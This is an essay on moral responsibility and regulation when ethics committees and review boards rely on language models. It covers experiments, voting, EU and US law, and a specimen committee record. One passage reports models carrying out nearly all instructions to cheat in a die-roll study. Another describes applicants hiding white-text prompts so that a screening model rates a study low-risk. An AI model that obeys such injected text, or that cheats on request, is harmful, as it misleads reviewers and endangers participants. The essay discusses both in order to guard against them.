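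On a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided alone rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points higher than people who decided with another person. Replacing that person with a computer changed the rating by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 8.9 points lower to 4.2 higher). These figures suggest that a computer diluted people's sense of responsibility about as much as another person did. The paper's abstract summarises the result as no effect on perceived responsibility, which could be misread to mean that machines leave it intact. A conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, so it helps to check which comparison a summary describes.

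Guilt and choices did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, whereas Falk and colleagues found that people chose worse in groups. With about 61 deciders in each arrangement, Kirchkamp and Strobel could have missed a moderate effect. The two studies also had different rules, which matters for committees. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's study, either partner could prevent the unequal split alone, so nobody could say that being fair was pointless. In Falk's groups, a member who spared the mice could save them only if seven others did the same.

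In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting a higher die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they delegated the reporting to a program and had to give it an explicit rule for each number. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without specifying it.

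When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines more often than people. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, but human agents often refused, even though the researchers paid them to comply.

In both experiments, replacing a human partner with a machine made no detectable difference to some of the likely worries, including how responsible people felt for the outcome and how much dishonesty they explicitly requested. The bigger dangers came from vague instructions and from agents that don't object. A coordinator who would never tell a colleague to leave out the brother's view might ask a model for "a clear recommendation the committee can adopt today". A human drafter might ask what to do about the brother,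 while the model may write a clear recommendation without asking. A committee shouldn't rely on its model to object, although misreporting a die roll is very different from drafting ethics advice and newer models may refuse more often.

### How often one vote decides

Suppose all nine members vote on whether to adopt the model's recommendation, and a simple majority wins. One member's vote decides the outcome only if the other eight split four to four, which they can do in 70 ways. If each independently approves with probability *p*, the chance of such a split is 70 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)⁴.

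One member's vote decides the outcome on a nine-member committee only if the other eight split evenly. If each colleague is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is 70/256, or about 27%. If the model's opinion makes each of them 80% likely to approve, the chance falls to about 4.6%, and at 90% it is about 0.5%. At 80%, the committee adopts the recommendation 98% of the time, even though nearly two of its members vote against it on average. A model's opinion can therefore determine the outcome of almost every case even when individual members disagree with it fairly often.

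The 80% is an illustration. Nobody has measured the figure for an ethics committee, and real members wouldn't all have the same probability. Independence is the least realistic assumption. Members who have read the same analysis may all miss the same fault, and when members talk to one another, one good objection can change several votes.

Someone whose vote has a 4.6% chance of deciding the result might conclude that an hour with the chart is a waste of time. This has some sense if she considers only her own evening, because the hour is about a sixth as likely to change the result through her vote as it was when that chance was 27%. But a man's life may depend on the result, so a one-in-22 chance of deciding it is still worth an hour.

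It is much weaker as an argument about what she answers for. When nine members approve unanimously, no single vote is decisive, so by this argument each could point to the other eight, and nobody would be responsible for something that all of them did. In any of Falk's groups where two people took the money, neither was decisive, but both had agreed to have the mice killed. The figure is also low partly because members follow the model, and a habit of deferring doesn't excuse deferring. Finally, the formula counts only her vote, but she can also speak. The brother asks why she thought one old remark was enough, and the odds that her vote would swing the result have no bearing on that.

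### A majority for the conclusion but not for the reason

Even when members read the analysis and vote as they think best, the committee may end up with reasons that are not its own. A smaller committee for the stroke case might consist of a chaplain, a doctor and a lawyer. All three accept that either of two reasons would justify recommending against a tracheostomy, and that the committee should not do so without at least one.

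| | The old remark was a firm refusal | A tracheostomy would burden him more than it helps | Recommend against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaplain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doctor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each member's views are consistent, but the committee, voting by majority, rejects both reasons and accepts a conclusion that needs at least one of them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that no voting procedure can always avoid it while reaching a verdict on every question, allowing members any consistent set of views, giving them equal weight and treating all the questions alike.

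Now suppose the model's analysis recommends against the tracheostomy because of the remark, and the chair puts the text to a vote. The chaplain approves it. So does the doctor, who agrees with the recommendation and doesn't want to hold up the meeting over a paragraph. The committee has adopted, by two votes to one, a text whose stated reason two of its three members reject. If the chair later tells the brother that the committee found the remark decisive, she will misreport its members' views.

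A chair's draft can go wrong in the same way. But someone who drafts after a discussion has heard the doctor talk about burdens and will probably mention them. An analysis written before the meeting may contain only one line of argument, and members who like its conclusion have little incentive to revise the reasoning.

The committee could vote on each reason and let the conclusion follow. It would then make no recommendation against the tracheostomy, although two of the three members want to make one. Or it could vote on the conclusion and say that the members reached it for different reasons. I think the second way is better when the committee is giving advice, because the doctors and the family can weigh each reason for themselves. The case for requiring a majority behind at least one reason is stronger in Texas, where a committee's finding can allow a hospital to stop treatment. A family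 shouldn't lose treatment because of a conclusion that the committee cannot jointly justify.

### Whether the committee can answer as a body

If no majority holds the stated reason, perhaps the committee itself answers for it. List and Pettit defend this view for organised groups. They argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about the options and controls which one it takes. Since a group's judgments can differ from those of its members, as in the table, blaming the members individually may leave part of the fault unaccounted for. The view also fits the brother's experience. A committee gave the advice, and the same committee will meet next month and can correct its mistake, apologise or change its rules.

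One objection to holding the committee responsible is that it lets individuals off. A doctor who never opened the chart can comfortably say "the committee decided." A hospital committee also has no salary to lose and usually no money of its own, so it can accept responsibility with little consequence for anyone. List and Pettit answer that a group's responsibility adds to that of its members and does not replace it. In the example, the doctor still answers for approving a paragraph she disagreed with, and the chair for never asking whether the members shared the reason.

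That answer is sound, but using a model makes one of their conditions harder to meet. A committee that adopts a finished analysis without comparing it with its members' views, or with what it advised last month, controls the recommendation but has hardly judged the options. To answer as a body, the committee needs to have considered the stated reason and be prepared to apply it to the next patient. Otherwise the members can answer only for their individual failures, and none of them can give the brother the explanation he wants.

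### When members should see the model's opinion

In many proposals, the model reviews a case before the committee does. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, suggest that research boards use language models to pre-screen protocols, after finding that the models could identify some errors and ethical issues. This order makes sense for catching a missing safety plan, but it is riskier when the model gives a moral opinion, because the members hear the model before they hear each other.

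Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied how such an opinion might affect people. Their 165 participants answered moral dilemmas, some after hearing a unanimous group of actors and others after hearing a synthetic voice that they took for an AI system. The researchers report that the voice influenced people more when it added a sentence or two of justification, and that it then influenced them about as much as the human majority did. I put limited weight on this preprint. It describes its conformity index as the distance from the answers of people who had heard no advice, yet treats a smaller distance as more conformity, which seems backwards. Its result on justification also differs from that of the trolley experiment with ChatGPT's advice, which found no detectable effect of adding an argument.

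A model could instead help members to prepare. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how much discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group. The gap shrank by 0.56 scale points among people who had first reflected with an AI's guidance, by 0.45 after static preparation and by 0.37 in the control groups. This could mean that people had understood one another's views better, but the paper acknowledges that opinion changes during the reflection itself might come from careful thought or from steering by the AI. A committee that saw only the narrower gap could not tell which had happened.

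During the meeting, a model can assist without taking a side. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, so the group had to pool them to find the right answer. In two-thirds of the groups, a model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The model wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without the model. Where the model addressed the whole group, members also shared more of their private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7).

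*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports less encouraging results from an earlier and larger experiment, in which 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups shared more information when GPT-4o facilitated, but neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator significantly affected their final decisions. The experiments used different tasks and models, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

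Córdova and colleagues also found that the model raised the odds of a unanimous vote more than fourfold. Because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, some of the gain in accuracy may be a gain in agreement. That is harmless when there is a right answer and the group has found it, but in an ethics case, unanimity can make a recommendation look better supported than it is.

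None of these studies compared different times for showing the model's opinion to an ethics committee, and the trials with individual clinicians don't settle the question either. For the sake of answerability, I would let the model check documents before the meeting and help share out speaking time during it, but show members its moral opinion only after they have discussed the case and voted once. If votes then change, the chair can ask each member who switched what persuaded them. This takes longer, so a committee with forty minutes for six cases would have to reserve it for those in which the family or the staff disagree.

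Members should also know which text came from the model. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents worked towards a shared description over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, though this reluctance weakened as AI agents made up more of the group. If a coordinator pastes the model's paragraph into her own memo without labelling it, she removes whatever caution a label would have prompted.

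### Voting, opposing and dissenting

Voting order also matters. In one version of the donation experiment, Falk and colleagues had people choose in turn, knowing what those before them had done. Once somebody had taken the money and destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money too. When nine members vote by show of hands, the last four may likewise see that five colleagues have already approved. If members write down their first votes at the same time, none of them can excuse their vote by saying that a majority had already approved.

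But a ballot that stays secret weakens answerability, because nobody can ask a member to defend a vote she may deny casting. Kirchkamp and Strobel list anonymity among the explanations psychologists have offered for selfish behaviour in groups. The committee can avoid both problems by having each member first write down a vote and a reason in secret. Once everyone has done so, the chair reads the votes and reasons out by name, and the committee then holds an open final vote.

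The member who writes the case against the model's conclusion can also argue it at the meeting. Córdova and colleagues had a model raise objections, but they combined these with summaries and prompts, so their results don't show what the objections contributed. Other members know that the member was assigned to disagree, and may listen politely without seriously considering her arguments. Members should take turns in the role, except the most junior, who may find it hardest to contradict a senior doctor.

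Researchers have tried using language models to help people in that position. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied counterarguments from a model in groups with unequal power, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared counterarguments with mediation. In the later experiment, senior members sent an average of about 15 messages each without support, about 15 with counterarguments and about 17 with mediation. Message counts don't show whether they took the objections seriously. On an ethics committee, an objection that comes through a model may protect a nurse from an angry colleague, but nobody has to defend it, so another member who finds it persuasive should take it up as her own.

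A committee can also give every member the power to stop a quick approval, much as each of Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants could always prevent the unfair split alone. Any member could require the committee to reopen the chart or call the brother before it adopts the model's analysis, but she could not impose her own recommendation. The rule would occasionally cause delay, but no member could then say that her doubts were useless because eight others were going to approve anyway.

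If a member still disagrees after the final vote, the committee should record her dissent and her reason for it. Rules on quorum and minutes may govern the form of the record, but its purpose is to let her answer for her own judgment and to show which reasoning she rejected. Dissenting would not excuse a member in the stroke case who knew that the man had made his remark after watching a film but never mentioned this. She would answer for her silence however she voted. From one written dissent in that case, the doctors would have learned, while the man was still alive, that someone on the committee did not think his old remark was enough.

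## What laws and professional rules require of the person who signs

A hospital ethics committee that records its members' votes and reasons usually does so by choice. Few laws specify how carefully the chair in the stroke case must read a recommendation before she signs it. Lawmakers and professional bodies have written much more about research boards, insurers and decisions made by computer, and those rules apply to ethics advice only in some cases.

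Texas regulates hospital committees more closely than most US states. A doctor whose refusal to continue treatment is under review can't sit on the committee that reviews it, and the committee must give the family a written explanation of its decision. A person once had to write that explanation, but a language model can now produce it in seconds, so the document no longer shows that anyone on the committee thought the matter through.

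### Who must vote on a study

The Common Rule governs most human research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires each institutional review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution. For an ordinary review, a majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve. A five-member board can therefore approve a study with three members present and two in favor. The Congressional Research Service (2026) treated the 2018 revision of this rule as current in April 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has nearly identical requirements for trials of the products it regulates, set out in eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) as amended to June 2026.

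Neither regulation mentions AI, but both make it hard to treat a model as a board member. A board may invite outside experts to help, but they cannot vote. Under the Common Rule, it must also keep a list of its members by name, with their degrees, experience and any relationship to the institution. Since an outside toxicologist can't vote without joining the board, a model's opinion shouldn't count towards a quorum or a majority either.

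The rules are less strict about how members reach their votes. Before approving a study, the board must determine, among other things, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and that the selection of participants is fair. No rule specifies how much of the application each member has to read or prevents a member from adopting a model's assessment of the risks.

A single reviewer can approve minimal-risk studies of the types on a federal list, but only the full board can refuse them. If a model wrongly rates such a study as safe, one inattentive reviewer is enough to let it through. A mistaken refusal has to get past the full board, so more people are in a position to catch an error that harms the investigator than one that harms participants.

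Exempt studies have even less protection. The Common Rule lists the kinds of research that can be exempt, but does not specify who decides whether a study qualifies. Interviews with adults can be exempt if the researcher's records don't readily identify anyone, or if disclosing the answers wouldn't expose people to prosecution or damage their job prospects. Otherwise the study can be exempt only if the board reviews how it will protect privacy.

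Suppose the sociologist who wants to interview undocumented farm workers promises to leave out their names. On a farm with a dozen workers, a job and a home village may be enough to identify someone. An administrator who confirms the model's proposal to classify the study as "exempt" has judged that those details are not enough to identify anyone.

### Refusals need reasons and approvals mostly don't

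Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an ethics board's minutes must show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, against or abstained. The board must also record its reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study, and summarise the discussion of any disputed issue. It does not have to give reasons for an approval that nobody disputed. A lone reviewer who decides that a study on the list of normally low-risk research is not low-risk must record why, but does not have to give reasons for agreeing that a listed study is low-risk.

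These requirements make sense as protection for investigators, who need to know why a board has stopped their work, but they do much less for participants. If nine members accept a model's favourable analysis without discussion, they can comply by recording their attendance and votes. If a participant is later injured, anyone inquiring into the injury would know who approved the study but might find no record of their reasons.

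Federal oversight of minutes has also focused on whether they contain the required items. The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) say in joint guidance that both have cited boards for inadequate minutes, with problems such as missing minutes, inaccurate attendance and incomplete votes. OHRP's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings Guidance for Institutions and IRBs* is non-binding, though the office says it still reflects its general thinking. A board that wants to be able to answer for an approval will have to record more than the required items.

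Both sets of rules make it easy to find someone to question. A board that registers to review FDA-regulated trials must name its chair and the senior officer responsible for overseeing the board, according to the eCFR. Under the Common Rule, an official must sign a written assurance that binds the institution to the rule. An institution that relies on another organisation's board must also document which duties each will carry out. No such requirement covers the vendor of a screening tool, even if its software shapes every application the board sees.

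### Guidance on a board's own use of AI

The best-known federal text on AI and research boards is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advised the US health secretary on protecting research participants. It covers studies that develop or test AI, including questions such as when researchers may train a program on medical records without consent. SACHRP concluded that much of this research complies with the rules but may not protect participants well enough. A board could use the text to review a study of a diagnostic program, but it gives no guidance on whether the board's own staff may use a chatbot.

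The government is now less able to fill this gap. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) recounts that the health department dissolved SACHRP in 2025, when OHRP also lost its director and other staff. Former members formed NACHRP, a private successor. Its first project is a lighter approval process for minimal-risk studies outside the federal rules, in which an administrative office could approve a study without a full board.

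OHRP's former director, Molly Klote, welcomed the plan but warned that such approval must not become a rubber stamp. She advised institutions to write their policy and train their staff before starting. Her warning was about ordinary paperwork, but it applies even more to an office where one person confirms a model's assessments all day. For these studies, the institution's own policy may be the only rule on who decides.

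Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, urge OHRP and other agencies to issue guidance on AI for boards, though mainly on the studies and applications that boards receive. In Kusterbeck's article, Seah said in November 2025 that no existing guidance specifically addressed generative AI in ethics review. Hosseini and colleagues made much the same complaint in a paper that Advarra promoted in March 2026. Harvard Catalyst has since published voluntary guides for boards that want an AI expert's advice, including on whether to use AI for triage and pre-review. A board may appoint the expert as a member or consult one from outside, but under the federal rules only a member can vote.

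According to *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), the EU's guidelines on generative AI in research (third version, May 2026) discourage substantial use of these tools in evaluating research proposals, because errors and bias could make an assessment unfair and uploading unpublished work could expose it. Both concerns apply equally to a protocol before an ethics board. But the guidelines are non-binding, and they address researchers, research organisations and funders, not ethics committees.

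The same guidelines warn funders about hidden prompts, which are instructions that an applicant hides in a document to influence a model that reviews it. An investigator could add a line in white text telling the model to rate the study as low-risk. A board member reading the printed protocol would see nothing unusual, and she might take the model's favourable summary as confirmation of her own view. An office that uses a screening tool should remove hidden text from applications first, because the signer would not find it even by reading carefully.

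### Europe's AI Act and hospital ethics tools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed requirements for human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires the vendor to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

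Article 26 puts duties on the organisation that uses a high-risk system. A hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It would also have to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and, for many systems, tell people when the system helps to decide their cases. A committee with forty minutes for six cases would find it hard to show that its members had enough support to oversee the system.

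Whether an ethics tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out ethics committees and research review, but it includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services such as healthcare, and systems for triaging emergency patients. A model that helped a public hospital choose who gets the last intensive care bed might qualify. The stroke case looks different because the question is whether the man would have wanted treatment, and nobody disputes that he is eligible for it.

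A tool could also be classed as high-risk through the rules on medical devices. Under EU law, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to inform treatment decisions, and if an outside body has to assess the device, the AI in it is high-risk. A vendor that advertises advice on whether to continue ventilation for a particular patient would be hard to distinguish from the makers of such software, but one that advertises help with writing committee notes probably would not be. The classification therefore depends largely on how the vendor describes its product, however the committee uses it.

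Even for a listed use, the Act can exempt a system that only prepares material for a human assessment or detects departures from earlier decisions. This exemption would cover some of the tasks in the Chat-IRB proposal, such as consistency checking. But a hospital that adapts a general chatbot to a high-risk purpose can become the provider under the Act and take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

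None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July. The National Law Review reported at the time that the law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European hospital that starts using an ethics tool in October 2026 could still sensibly adopt Article 26 as its own policy, because the article makes the hospital responsible for choosing competent people and giving them what they need.

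### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they are narrower for decisions that use health data. A decision about life-sustaining treatment is clearly significant, so the dispute would be over whether a computer alone had made it.

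A signature doesn't settle that, because guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The members in the stroke case had the authority to reject the model's analysis, but their competence is open to question. They read the coordinator's summary instead of the chart, so they didn't consider all the relevant data.

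The EU's highest court widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

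The brother's position is similar. The committee can't explain why the remark counted for so much, and the vendor would deny having advised on the case. If the members nearly always follow the model, he could argue from SCHUFA that its analysis was the real decision. But SCHUFA concerned a credit score, not a paragraph of moral argument, and the committee only advises the people who decide. A court might well conclude that doctors who spoke to the family and considered the advice had made the decision themselves. His argument would be stronger in a hospital where doctors treat the committee's recommendation as final.

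Article 22 has little to do with research review. It protects people when their personal data are used to make a decision about them, but a review board judges a protocol, usually before anyone has enrolled.

The United Kingdom's version of the rule changed in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and doesn't count as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept tighter ones for health data, so a British patient's protection depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

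A committee therefore has good reason to keep a record of what its members did. The record would show involvement under any of these tests if it said that a member called the brother, found that the remark was less firm than the summary suggested, and rewrote the paragraph. A low override rate would prove little about whether members were involved.

### Doctors, lawyers, insurers and editors

Professional bodies have issued guidance and rules faster than legislatures have passed laws. The main professional sources are recommendations by the Federation of State Medical Boards (2024), a position paper by the American College of Physicians (2024), Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (2024), and the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. California's Senate Bill 1120, a statute on insurers, is more specific than these documents or other legislation.

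| Rule | Who comes under it | What a person must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 1120 | Health insurers in California | A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue decides whether care is medically necessary | State law since January 2025 |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Doctors who use AI in treating patients | Be ready to give their own reasons for following the output or departing from it | Recommendations to the boards that license doctors |
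| American College of Physicians | Its members, who practise internal medicine | Use AI to complement their own reasoning and never to replace it | Professional policy |
| Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers who use generative AI for clients | Check the output as far as the tool and the task require | Advisory; the states enforce their own rules |
| Medical journal editors | Authors who submit articles | Disclose AI use and take responsibility for the whole text | A condition of publication in journals that follow the rules |

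None of these laws and rules was written for ethics committees. The medical federation's recommendations would cover a doctor who asks a chatbot what to do about the stroke patient instead of calling the committee. They are less clear about a doctor who follows the committee's advice without knowing that a model drafted it. Committee members who are not doctors, such as chaplains and lay members, have no medical licence that could be taken away.

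The federation's standard still fits ethics advice best, because it concerns reasons more than results. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale of her own may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. By the same standard, the chair would have failed in her duty by signing a paragraph she could not defend, even if its conclusion was right. The brother would not have to prove that the committee reached the wrong answer, which he could rarely do.

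Opinion 512 allows more reliance on testing. A lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts may not have to read them all. She can check the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and, if they are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. An ethics committee could do the same with summaries of long protocols, but not with judgments about how much an old remark should count. The opinion concerns lawyers' duties to clients, so it doesn't directly cover a lawyer who sits on a hospital committee, or the members of a bar association's own ethics committee when they write an opinion for the profession.

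Senate Bill 1120 goes furthest in defining what a reviewer must consider. It bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances. The 1.2-second denials that ProPublica reported at Cigna would be hard to reconcile with this duty. The law regulates insurers, so it doesn't apply to the stroke committee, but a hospital could easily adapt it by requiring whoever signs to have considered the chart, what the patient is known to have wanted, and what each close relative says.

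The journal editors' rule mainly covers who can be an author. An author must approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. The editors exclude chatbots because a chatbot can't be responsible for a text's accuracy, integrity or originality. The rule applies to a committee only if the committee publishes its analysis. The reasoning applies more widely, because a model listed as a committee member couldn't be responsible for the analysis either.

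### The case against requiring a human

All of these rules assume that a person can notice when the machine is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that make this assumption and argues that it is mostly false. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. The policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

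The experiments with doctors support his first point. The doctors in Pakistan had training, time and a clear task, but planted errors still lowered their scores. His second point could apply in a hospital. A vendor might assure the purchasing committee that "a human makes every final decision", so nobody asks how often the model leaves out a relative's objection. After the stroke patient dies, the vendor could repeat that sentence to argue that the chair is to blame. A rule meant to protect the patient would then shield the vendor and put the chair in a moral crumple zone.

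Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that lawmakers often fail to specify what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected and being someone to hold accountable. Each role needs different support. The chair needs time and access to the chart to correct a model's errors, and she needs to have thought about the argument to give reasons, but she only needs to be named to take the blame. A law that only requires a human decision may have been meant to ensure that someone corrects errors and gives reasons, but it can easily ensure only that there is someone to blame.

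They also reject the idea that adding a person to a machine automatically combines the strengths of both. The combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. In this case, the committee didn't have to discuss how much the remark mattered because the model had written the paragraph for them, yet the recommendation looked as though nine people had weighed it.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. A hospital could offer results showing how well its committee catches deliberately planted errors, though these would show much more about members' ability to spot factual and legal mistakes than about their moral judgment.

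### Having someone to ask

A defender of the rules can accept most of this and reply that they at least give the public someone to ask. Even a signer who corrects nothing can be required to explain herself, which gives her a reason to refuse to sign. In California, for example, when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, its written notice to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The brother in the stroke case would have welcomed a similar notice.

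Some evidence suggests that having to answer for their work also changes how people do it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots (Mosier and colleagues, 1998), telling pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, but those who personally felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable might make people careful, or careful people might be more likely to feel accountable.

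Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on accountability and found that being accountable improves thinking only under certain conditions. People reason most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience that is well informed, cares how they reached it, and has views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to drift towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves mostly defend what they decided.

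A signature at the end of the process fails most of these conditions. The chair signs after the committee has decided, and the only person she might expect to question her is the brother, whose view she already knows. A hospital could make the signature more useful by telling members at the start of each case that an ethicist from another hospital may pick it for questioning. The ethicist would ask how they weighed the remark, without revealing what she would have advised. This suggestion is an inference from laboratory studies, most of which did not involve AI, and it would take some of an ethicist's time.

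Experience in the courts also suggests that having someone to blame isn't enough to prevent errors. Lawyers have long been answerable for what they sign, and judges have sanctioned them for citing cases that a chatbot invented, yet courts keep receiving such filings. Nobody knows how many more there would be without this duty. The lawyers could usually have checked their citations, since looking up a case takes minutes, but a committee member weighing an old remark has no such quick check.

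The defender's reply works best when a rule binds the institution as well as the signer. If the law requires only the chair's signature, a hospital can comply by giving her a form to sign. Under a rule like Article 26 of the AI Act, the hospital would also have to show that she was competent, had the authority to reject the model's advice and received enough support to use that authority. The brother could then also ask the chief medical officer why the committee had forty minutes for six patients.

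## Writing the record and making the signature count

The chair may not meet the brother in the stroke case until weeks later, after dealing with dozens of other patients. By then she may misremember why the old remark settled the matter, so how well she can answer him will depend largely on what the committee wrote down at the time.

### What a later reader needs to find out

The file should show exactly what the coordinator gave the model and what the model returned, because a differently worded prompt may produce the opposite recommendation. It should also record what each signer thought before reading the model's analysis, which parts of the analysis the committee accepted or rejected and why, who dissented, and who signed in what role.

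A busy committee will be most tempted to skip recording members' views before they see the model's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness testimony, with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last case. Of those who gave a verdict before seeing the advice, 66.2% judged that case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. But when both groups had seen the wrong advice and could confirm or change their verdicts, only 43.2% of the first group were right, which was not significantly different from 34.2% of the second.

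Few people adopted the system's verdict outright. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with it and 32 settled on "medium" probability of guilt. Something similar could happen on an ethics committee, and the final text would not show it. A member who was sure on Monday that the old remark was not a refusal may sign a paragraph on Wednesday that calls it "significant, though not conclusive". Her note from Monday would let a reader see that her view had changed and ask why.

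### A specimen

The record below concerns an invented 67-year-old patient, Mr D. He has been on a ventilator for 16 days after a cardiac arrest, cannot communicate, and has no surrogate. According to ASBH, when it is unclear who should decide, those involved should have an established and fair procedure to turn to. In this hospital, two doctors decide after hearing from the ethics committee, and one of the doctors must have had no part in the patient's care.

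| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May the doctors withdraw Mr D.'s ventilator? Staff have found no relatives, friends or written directive. |
| Given to the model | The coordinator's 380-word summary of the chart, with the prompt "Identify the ethical issues and acceptable options, and recommend one." The summary left out the shelter where he had lived. |
| Model | Hospital ethics tool, model version 4.2, standing instructions of 2 February. Full prompt and output in log entry 118, 9 March, 10:15. |
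| Model analysis | Recommended withdrawal, because recovery was unlikely and nobody could say that he would want to continue. Suggested tracing acquaintances through his pharmacy. |
| Views before reading it | Chair and doctor: continue for two weeks, because the prognosis is uncertain. Chaplain: undecided. Nurse: withdraw, because he grimaces whenever staff clear his airway. |
| Checks | The chaplain telephoned the shelter. A worker there said Mr D. had twice agreed to hospital treatment last year. The doctor spoke to the neurologist, who expects a clearer prognosis in two weeks. |
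| Accepted | The pharmacy search. |
| Rejected | The recommendation. Having nobody to speak for him is not evidence that he would refuse treatment. |
| Recommendation | Continue ventilation until 23 March, treat his discomfort, keep looking for people who know him, then meet again. |
| Dissent | Nurse: two more weeks of this is too much to put him through for a small chance of recovery. |
| Signatures | A. Moreno, chair, for the recommendation and its reasons. L. Brandt, coordinator, for the accuracy of the corrected summary. |

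A committee in a hurry might write "AI-assisted, reviewed by committee" instead. That line would be true of this meeting, but also of one where four people glanced at the analysis and approved the withdrawal. If a friend of Mr D. turned up in April, she could not learn from it that the coordinator's summary had omitted the shelter, or that anyone had called there. With the full record, she could also dispute the committee's reasoning, for example by arguing that it gave too much weight to his agreeing to treatment last year, when he expected to recover.

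Software can fill in the prompt, output, version and time. People should write the rest, because a model could also generate convincing first views and reasons for rejecting its own advice. The software could withhold the analysis until every member has filed a view, but that wouldn't ensure the views are thoughtful. If the same sentence appears under "Rejected" for ten patients, somebody should ask the committee why.

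### Why the model and version belong in the record

Another model might have recommended keeping Mr D. on the ventilator. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama and colleagues put each of their 60 dilemmas to five models three times and compared the models' majority answers. Pairs of models agreed in 79.0% of comparisons on the 59 dilemmas that all five answered, so swapping one model for another changed the yes-or-no answer about one time in five.

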